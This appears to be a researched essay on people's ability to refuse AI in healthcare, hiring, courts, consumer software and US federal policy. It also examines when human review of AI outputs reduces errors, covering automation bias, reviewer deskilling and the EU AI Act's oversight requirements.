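Human decisions may be worse than an AI system's. A judge can be biased, and a doctor can act on a hunch that neither doctor nor patient can explain. The relevant comparison is between a particular system and the person who would replace it. If an AI system missed 5 fractures in every 100 and the available doctor missed 10, a patient who refused the AI would double the risk of a missed fracture.

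Patients can presumably refuse an AI scan reader even if it is more accurate, since competent adults may refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives. The case for a right to refuse is much weaker when the decision affects other people. If defendants at a bail hearing could choose between a risk score and a judge's unaided opinion, those with low scores would choose the score and those with high scores would choose the judge. The court could then release more people who are dangerous than it would under either method alone.

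Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Such a right would protect people from a badly built system. But calibration is a property of groups, so it does little to protect a defendant whose circumstances the score leaves out.

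#### Concern about society

A patient who refuses AI out of concern for society will not change how AI develops, but people can decline to take part in something they object to without expecting to stop it, as conscientious objectors do. It is less clear that others should have to pay for an alternative. Hospitals don't keep paper files for patients who worry about computerisation. Concern for society is therefore a good reason not to punish patients who refuse, but a fairly weak reason to fund a second service.

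#### Cost

The cost of offering a second service without AI depends on whether the staff and skills for it would exist anyway. If 1% of a hospital's 50,000 patients a year refuse AI, and reading each of their scans without it takes a radiologist ten extra minutes, the extra work comes to about 83 hours a year, which a large hospital can absorb. But if its radiologists can no longer read scans unaided, the hospital has to employ someone specially for those 500 patients, and the cost per patient is far higher.

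Refusers can also burden others, since those 83 hours add to other patients' waiting times. A fee would shift the burden back to refusers, but it would penalize them and leave refusal mainly to people with money.

Accepting AI can also make life harder for those who refuse it. Suppose an insurer lets customers decline an AI check of their driving. The safest drivers accept it to get a discount, so the insurer treats everyone else as a higher risk. The next-safest drivers then have a reason to accept, and so on, until refusing looks like an admission of bad driving. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this process, known as unravelling, in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011).

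The computer etiquette blogger points out that each refusal also has a benefit, because it gives an organisation practice at working without AI. That practice has some value for every patient when the system goes down.

The case for a right to refuse is strong for AI note-taking, where the decision mainly affects the patient and the doctor can still type the notes, but weak for bail, where other people bear much of the risk. Ploug and Holm's defence of such a right and Huq's scepticism about it are more compatible than their titles suggest, because the right can be justified in a clinic without being justified everywhere.

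### When a right to decline changes nothing

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) gives a precise condition under which even a well-justified right is useless to the person who holds it.

In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and act through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also cheat. Each then sees which kind the other has chosen. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, with 5, 3, 1 and 0 as example values.

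In the basic version, nobody can refuse the deal. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit those who have committed themselves to cooperating. Cooperative people become rarer over time, and demand for moral AI disappears. An extension adds a right to refuse. Either person can call off the deal after seeing the other's AI, and both then get o, the *outside option*.

If walking away is worth less than being cheated (o < S), declining is never the better choice. With the illustrative values, S is 0, so if o is −1, even a person who is certain of being cheated does better by going ahead. In this case, giving everyone the right to decline doesn't change what anyone does.

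If walking away is worth 2, people have reason to turn down anyone whose AI can cheat. One possible result is that everybody, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI in order to be accepted. Nobody then declines a deal, because the threat of refusal is enough. A very low refusal rate could therefore mean that the right to refuse does nothing or that it works perfectly. But a better outside option doesn't guarantee this result, because the model has other equilibria in which selfish people still come out ahead.

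The model covers declining to deal with people who use AI, not refusing to use AI or to be judged by it, but its reasoning about the outside option also applies here. A claimant who would otherwise get no benefit will go through an AI-run benefits process even if they expect it to make a mistake. A radical monopoly has the same effect on a much larger scale. An office that wants people to be able to refuse may therefore achieve more by keeping its staffed counter open than by rewriting its consent form.

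### What experiments show about defaults

People tend to keep whatever option they get if they do nothing. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is large for such a small intervention, though the effect varied widely between studies.

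Web search, unlike organ donation, is something people do every day. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used.

Researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. On this evidence, Google users were staying because they preferred Google, or at least thought they did.

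Results from other groups complicate that conclusion. The researchers offered some people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After that, they received no further instructions and could switch back to Google at any time. Bing's share among them was 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

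In a third group, 58% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks. When the researchers then asked them to choose again without payment, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

The experiment bears on AI defaults in two ways. First, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, which is one reason people stay with a default. Second, the experiment suggests that asking people what they want may reveal little if they have tried only one option. A patient who has had only AI-documented appointments for five years can't easily judge what an appointment without AI would be like. The researchers found that making Bing the default and offering a choice some time later would change market shares far more than offering one at the outset. A clinic could similarly let patients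 experience both kinds of appointment before asking which they prefer.

Search engines are an easy case for refusal because people can switch to a free alternative privately and in a few clicks. They don't have to say no to a doctor, as a patient refusing medical AI might.

### Patients who object to AI note-taking

Very few patients refuse AI scribes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Kaiser Permanente in California that covered more than 2.5 million uses and found a refusal rate below 0.5%. Kaiser told patients about the scribes through standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation. The much smaller palliative care pilot in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* recorded patient consent in all 21 cases where two trainee doctors went ahead with a scribe.

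Surveys find much more reluctance. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) questioned 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the relevant questions, 13 said they would be unlikely or very unlikely to opt in to an AI scribe, and 12 preferred that the clinic not use one at all. That preference was most common among people aged 60 and over (8 of 21). The sample is tiny and came from one clinic, so the rates could be quite different among patients in general. But if the true objection rate were anywhere near Kaiser's, 12 objectors out of 54 would be very unlikely.

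Patients seem much less likely to consent to an AI scribe when they are told more about it. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients at a New York health system who had already had appointments with a scribe. Given a brief description, 84 of them (81.6%) consented. When a longer version explained the AI features, the data storage and the role of companies, the number fell to 57 (55.3%). The respondents were paid volunteers and most had degrees, so the drop might be different in a real clinic, but the result suggests that some of the consent clinics obtain depends on telling patients little.

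Patients also find it harder to refuse when their doctor asks in person. As one doctor put it to Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 of the 17 family physicians studied in the Toronto area described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a demand on the consultation. A rushed doctor therefore has good reason to keep the explanation short.

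Patients who feel unable to refuse may protect themselves by saying less. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health with a scribe running, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. A clinic's refusal rate would not reflect this, since every patient could accept the scribe while those who most needed to talk told their doctors less.

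For now, patients who decline an AI scribe usually have an adequate alternative. UCSF Health, a California hospital system, tells patients that its doctors can use a scribe only with the patient's permission. KFF Health News tells patients that a clinician will probably go back to taking notes by hand if they decline, and that they can ask to pause the scribe for a sensitive topic. Leins's experience shows that not every practice offers this, and there seem to be no figures on how often practices turn away patients who refuse.

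Asking patients about AI at the start of an appointment also comes too late for some systems. Olenski (2026) points out in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect* that an algorithm may already have determined which appointment a patient is offered or which message reaches a doctor. The patient can turn off the AI scribe in the room but may never learn about the software that arranged the visit.

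### Blind and low-vision job seekers

Job applicants are less able to refuse than patients are. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people, seven of whom had jobs, between June and September 2024. Many used AI to get past employers' software, for example by asking ChatGPT which keywords a screening system might look for.

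Others deliberately declined to use AI tools, which Imteyaz and colleagues call "strategic refusal". One participant avoided AI in her job search because she didn't want employers to use it on her, and she hoped to help set a standard. She feared that software would reject her for saying she didn't drive, while a person reading the form might call her anyway.

Her refusal was sincere, but it applied only to her own tools. She could not turn off the employers' screening, and declining to use AI herself may have made it harder to get past. Another participant also chose not to use AI tools, but he knew that the job sites he relied on had long used matching algorithms.

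Participants avoided AI screening most effectively through personal contacts. One found work through informational interviews, with a relative's help on the résumé, and others relied on recommendations from friends. This alternative is adequate only for applicants who have such contacts. It is also hard to tell whether participants refused AI tools or were excluded by them because, as Imteyaz and colleagues note, some may have been turning down tools that never worked properly with a screen reader.

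### Judges who ignore risk scores

Judges can refuse to use software more easily than most people because they have high status and wide discretion, and are unlikely to be dismissed for it. Many judges in Pennsylvania ignored a tool that the state introduced in July 2020 to estimate a defendant's risk of reconviction on a scale from 0 to 18. Judges do not see the number. For people at low or high risk, the sentencing form includes a suggestion to seek "Additional Information", usually a background report from the probation department.

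Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges, three probation officers and four current and former staff of the commission that built the tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". The sample is small because only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but the commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

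Several of the judges had no idea where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool. Much of what Pruss found therefore fails the first condition of refusal and is better described as non-use.

Public opposition contributed to this outcome. The commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile. A state law still obliged it to introduce a tool, so it removed the most controversial features one by one, including the risk score on the judge's form. Opponents failed to stop the tool, but they helped make it too uninformative for judges to bother with, which is arguably an indirect form of collective refusal.

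RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that the vast majority of jurisdictions with pretrial risk tools treat them as advisory, and that judges frequently ignore them. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer the tools can override them too. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, drew on interviews in four large US criminal courts and found that some judges used the scores selectively, as a strategy for managing competing pressures.

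A judge's freedom to ignore a score gives the defendant no power to refuse one, and it can help or hurt the defendant depending on the judge. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Research from Virginia, by contrast, found that the state's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they often didn't.

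### AI bundled into consumer software

Companies can also make AI hard to refuse by adding it to a product people already have. From 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant Copilot to Australian Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, which include Word and Excel. At the same time, it raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

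In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but according to the regulator, subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised for not having been clearer and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

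These subscribers knew about Copilot, and the Classic plan was an adequate alternative, but according to the regulator they had no reasonable way of finding out about it. The case shows how consumer law can protect people's ability to refuse AI without giving them a right to refuse it. Microsoft is accused of hiding the Classic plan, and it might have had no case to answer if it had never offered one.

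Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. When users complained that they couldn't remove the assistant's button, WhatsApp told the BBC that the feature was optional, since nobody had to press it. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused its dominant position by pre-installing the assistant without users asking for it.

The dispute then turned to rival chatbots. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp's business service. In December the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it thought the policy likely breached competition rules and that it intended to impose interim measures.

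If the Commission wins, WhatsApp users will have more chatbots to choose from, but that won't help someone who wants no chatbot in WhatsApp. Only the original Italian complaint, about pre-installation, comes close to that person's concern, and the legal test there is still harm to competition.

### The opt-out that US agencies no longer have to offer

US federal policy briefly contained something close to a general right to refuse. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memo M-24-10, which covered AI that affected people's rights, such as systems that help decide on benefits. Agencies had to let people conveniently opt out in favour of a human alternative "where practicable". The opt-out had to be prominent, readily available and accessible.

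As an example of the policy, the White House said that airport travellers would be able to opt out of facial recognition without being delayed or losing their place in line. This example meets all three conditions of refusal if travellers notice the sign.

The memo also included exceptions that addressed the main objections to a right to refuse. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations, because the people most eager to opt out might be the ones the agency was looking for. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if providing it would cause the agency undue hardship. These exceptions were sensible, but the hardship waiver also let an agency weaken the right by cutting back its human service.

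Memo M-25-21 replaced the earlier federal memo, M-24-10, in April 2025 and dropped its opt-out requirement, though agencies may still offer an opt-out. The new memo kept several other protections for what it calls high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight. People harmed by an AI-assisted decision should still have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Under the general federal policy, a benefits claimant may therefore get a person to review a decision afterwards, but has no assurance of being able to keep AI out of it.

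## Reviewing and correcting what the system produces

People who can't keep AI out of a decision depend on a reviewer to notice its mistakes and correct them before they take effect. Organisations that use AI for serious work usually promise this check. Its value depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a reviewer who is bad at this can leave more mistakes than no review would.

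### Three ways to arrange review

In the strictest arrangement, a person *approves each output* before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads and signs every AI-drafted note. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.

A person can instead *monitor for exceptions*. The system acts by itself, and the reviewer steps in when something looks wrong. For example, a bank's software might approve ordinary loans while a clerk looks into the unusual ones. This is usually called having a "human on the loop".

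In the loosest arrangement, a person sets goals and reviews totals. An employer might decide what its CV-sorting system should look for, then check each month what share of older applicants it rejected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer called systemic oversight. Reviewing totals can reveal patterns that nobody would see in single cases, but it doesn't correct those cases. An applicant whom the software wrongly turned down in March stays rejected even if the employer fixes the software in April.

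High volume is a strong reason to have people check only exceptions instead of approving every output. At two minutes each, approving 1,000 outputs a day takes more than 33 hours of work, while checking 50 exceptions takes less than two hours.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) take the strict view that approving outputs as a matter of routine is only another step in the process and provides no oversight, even if a person approves every one. A clerk who closely examines 50 doubtful loans may do more good than one who clicks "approve" 1,000 times.

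Because AI agents carry out many steps for each task, they make people more likely to click "approve" without checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they permit.

### What a reviewer needs

When is oversight effective? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that its main aim is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

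- *Power to intervene.* The person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores.
- *Access to the relevant facts.* The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it.
- *Self-control.* The person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
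- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

The doctor in the hypothetical hospital group can edit the notes and wants to get them right. But by evening, the doctor may not remember whether the third patient of the day takes 15 or 50 milligrams, and so may not know whether the dose in the notes needs correcting.

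Sterz and colleagues point out that moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions. On their account, an effective reviewer is morally responsible for reducing the risk and also intends to reduce it. All four conditions come in degrees, and they do not specify how much of each is enough for a particular job.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues compared the four conditions with a near-final version of the Act and found that most of these requirements match them.

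| Condition | Closest requirement in the Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The reviewer can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | How much time the reviewer has to do so |
| Access to the facts | The reviewer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether the reviewer understands the system's input |
| Self-control | The reviewer can "remain aware" of automation bias | Any limit on hours or caseload |
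| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent, though fines give organisations a reason to comply | Whether the reviewer has a conflict of interest |

The requirement about automation bias is limited, because a tired reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. Article 14 requires the provider to make good oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer understands a system's limitations well enough. Technical standards may settle some of these questions, and courts will probably have to settle the rest.

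Article 14 also requires that the reviewer be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. That comes close to a power of refusal, but it belongs to the reviewer, so a job applicant can't invoke it.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 4% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 30 errors and misses 20, but also turns 38 of the 950 correct outputs into wrong ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 58.

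This reviewer is much more likely to change a wrong output than a correct one, but still makes the results worse overall because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

To find when review helps, call the share of wrong outputs the error rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes the *hit rate*, and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes the *false-alarm rate*. Review removes errors equal to the hit rate times the error rate, as a share of all outputs. It adds errors equal to the false-alarm rate times the share of outputs that were correct. It therefore helps only if

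hit rate × error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. The same reviewer would break even at a system error rate of 6.25%. At an error rate of 10%, review would cut errors from 100 to 76. At 1%, it would increase errors from 10 to about 44.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If two such people worked independently and either could change an output, they would miss only 8 of the 50 errors but would wrongly change about 74 correct outputs. This can still be worthwhile when missing an error is more serious than changing a correct output. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct match, nobody acts on it, which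 is often less serious than detaining the wrong person.

The calculation counts all errors equally. If each error the system made did five times as much harm as each error the reviewer added, review would cut the total harm in the original example from 250 units to 138, even though it increased the number of errors.

The formula also assumes that every justified change fixes an error and every unjustified one introduces one. But a doctor may spot a wrong dose and replace it with a different wrong dose. If a fifth of the 30 justified changes went wrong like this, 64 errors would remain instead of 58. On the other hand, many unnecessary changes are harmless, such as rewording a sentence that was already accurate. Deployers can estimate their own reviewers' rates by planting known errors among the outputs.

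### Do reviewers rely on AI too much?

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, lowers the hit rate. A reviewer who accepts everything has hit and false-alarm rates of zero and leaves all the system's errors in place. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good, and it raises the false-alarm rate.

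How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of automation bias, since they may agree because it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a better measure, the number of cases in which someone first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong output. In a 2024 experiment, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The researchers found a 7% rate of such reversals, although the experts' performance generally improved with AI.

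The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

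#### Professionals who had a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

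One group of 460 chose without AI advice. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality, while 477 got advice from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Unaided participants tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one.

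Participants often went against the AI system's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance as algorithm aversion. People can evidently disregard most of a system's recommendations and still pick up its bias.

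EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. The second is based on participants' tendency to override advice to suit their own preferences, which were sometimes also discriminatory. But participants had only six facts about each applicant and little at stake, and a manager who meets the candidates might notice more.

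#### Judges who had a risk score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research, most of it American, on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. It found no sign that judges relied on the scores too much, as automation bias would predict.

Their strongest evidence is the first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrong decisions, in both directions, did not differ significantly from the rates of judges who decided without the score. In separate research on sentencing in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score's influence fell over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it.

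But judges who override a score don't necessarily improve on it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A random override is as likely to reverse a correct recommendation as a wrong one, so it helps only if more than half the recommendations are wrong. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while the weaker ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct.

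Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should calm fears of automation bias in the law. That seems right for these tools. Most are simple scores based on a few factors such as age and criminal record, and the judges already distrusted some of them. We can infer much less about how people would respond to a fluent four-paragraph draft that looks like a colleague's work.

### Why the findings differ

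Some of the difference comes from the task. A bail judge has a police report, two lawyers' arguments and often the defendant in the room, any of which can contradict the score. Someone labelling data may have only the item and the AI system's suggestion. People who see the suggestion before forming a view also tend to anchor on it. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making reviewers think about a case first partly counters this anchoring, though the reviewers then like the system less.

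*Workload* has a less consistent effect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias most dangerous. But *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. This may be because hurried people skip whichever step takes longest, so they accept the output when checking it is slow and ignore the system when consulting it is slow. The data-labelling experiment fits this explanation, since participants let more errors through when correcting them took extra work.

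*Accountability* can also improve or weaken review. Reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if a hospital requires a written report for every override and none for approvals, its doctors have a good reason to approve. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer instructions on when to override AI, which would cost most organisations little to write.

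### Review as a daily job

Most experiments on oversight are short, while a real reviewer may do the job for years. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

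Faas and colleagues then followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI learning assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. Every week, each tutor read logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations. The students had already read the assistant's answers by then, so the tutors could only improve future ones.

Reviewing five conversations a week is a light load, and the tutors found the work mostly tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. But they complained that it was repetitive, that they had little contact with students or one another, and that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once. When the researchers let tutors filter the conversations and share interesting ones, the work became more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors still doubted that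 it mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can't remove that doubt if the feedback has no visible effect on the system.

The study did not measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, so it doesn't show that bored reviewers miss more. But boredom threatens both self-control and fitting intentions, and errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, even with the same skill and effort.

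### Whether reviewers lose their skills

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

The most discussed evidence in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those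 done without it in the three months after.

They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues report it as about 6%.

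It is less clear that the doctors lost any skill. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never got the software. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may simply have been busier and more tired. In the second period, even doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived, which supports his explanation.

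These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have lost the skill in three months. A change in attention seems more likely. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, Joel Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when detection software was running, and that habit could carry over to examinations without it.

The study is weak evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill, but it is a good reason to investigate further. Bengio and colleagues called for more research on such effects in February 2026. A convincing follow-up would include centres without the software and check whether detection recovers after doctors work unaided for some time.

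The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who practised maths with a standard chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. This suggests that in a hospital, the greater danger may be to trainees who have never worked without AI.

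*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that hospitals need to maintain pathologists' expertise even if AI can handle the volume of cases, because overseeing the AI requires that expertise. Regular sessions without AI are one way to do this. However, doctors may miss more adenomas in such sessions, since trials have generally found that detection software helps them find more while it is on.

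### When the system is better than the reviewer

There is some evidence for letting a system work alone when it makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the better performer and worsen them when the AI was.

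A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still reduce its errors. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, would be wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer corrects half the system's errors and mistakenly changes only 0.5% of its correct outputs, errors fall from 20 per 1,000 outputs to about 15. The reviewer needs to notice the kinds of mistakes the system makes and leave most outputs alone.

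Human review is less likely to reduce errors as systems improve. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches half of its errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct outputs, which few people can manage. Once a system is accurate enough, having a person approve every output therefore does more harm than good, at least where all errors matter equally.

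The case against human review is weaker when people check only the doubtful outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has a single answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses. In the original example, suppose the system could pick out 100 doubtful outputs containing 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those, would fix 18 errors and add about 3, leaving 35, compared with 58 when the reviewer checked everything. The 20 errors outside the doubtful group would still get through, so the method depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty.

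Somebody also has to notice when the error rate changes. A system that was wrong 1% of the time last year may be wrong much more often after a software update or when a hospital begins to treat a different group of patients. Reviewing totals and a random sample of outputs is a better way to detect such changes than approving every output.

Finally, a system with a lower error rate isn't necessarily better in every respect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring model discriminated, yet it predicted performance correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair model.

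### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. In his view, promising oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human supposedly makes the final decision.

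In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of a proprietary risk score in his sentencing, partly because he couldn't examine how it worked. The state's supreme court allowed such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion therefore helped make an otherwise questionable tool acceptable.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

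Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before working out what makes it effective, and they point to cases where people did catch errors. One case comes from a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers, who had other information about each family, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they had not been told about the fault.

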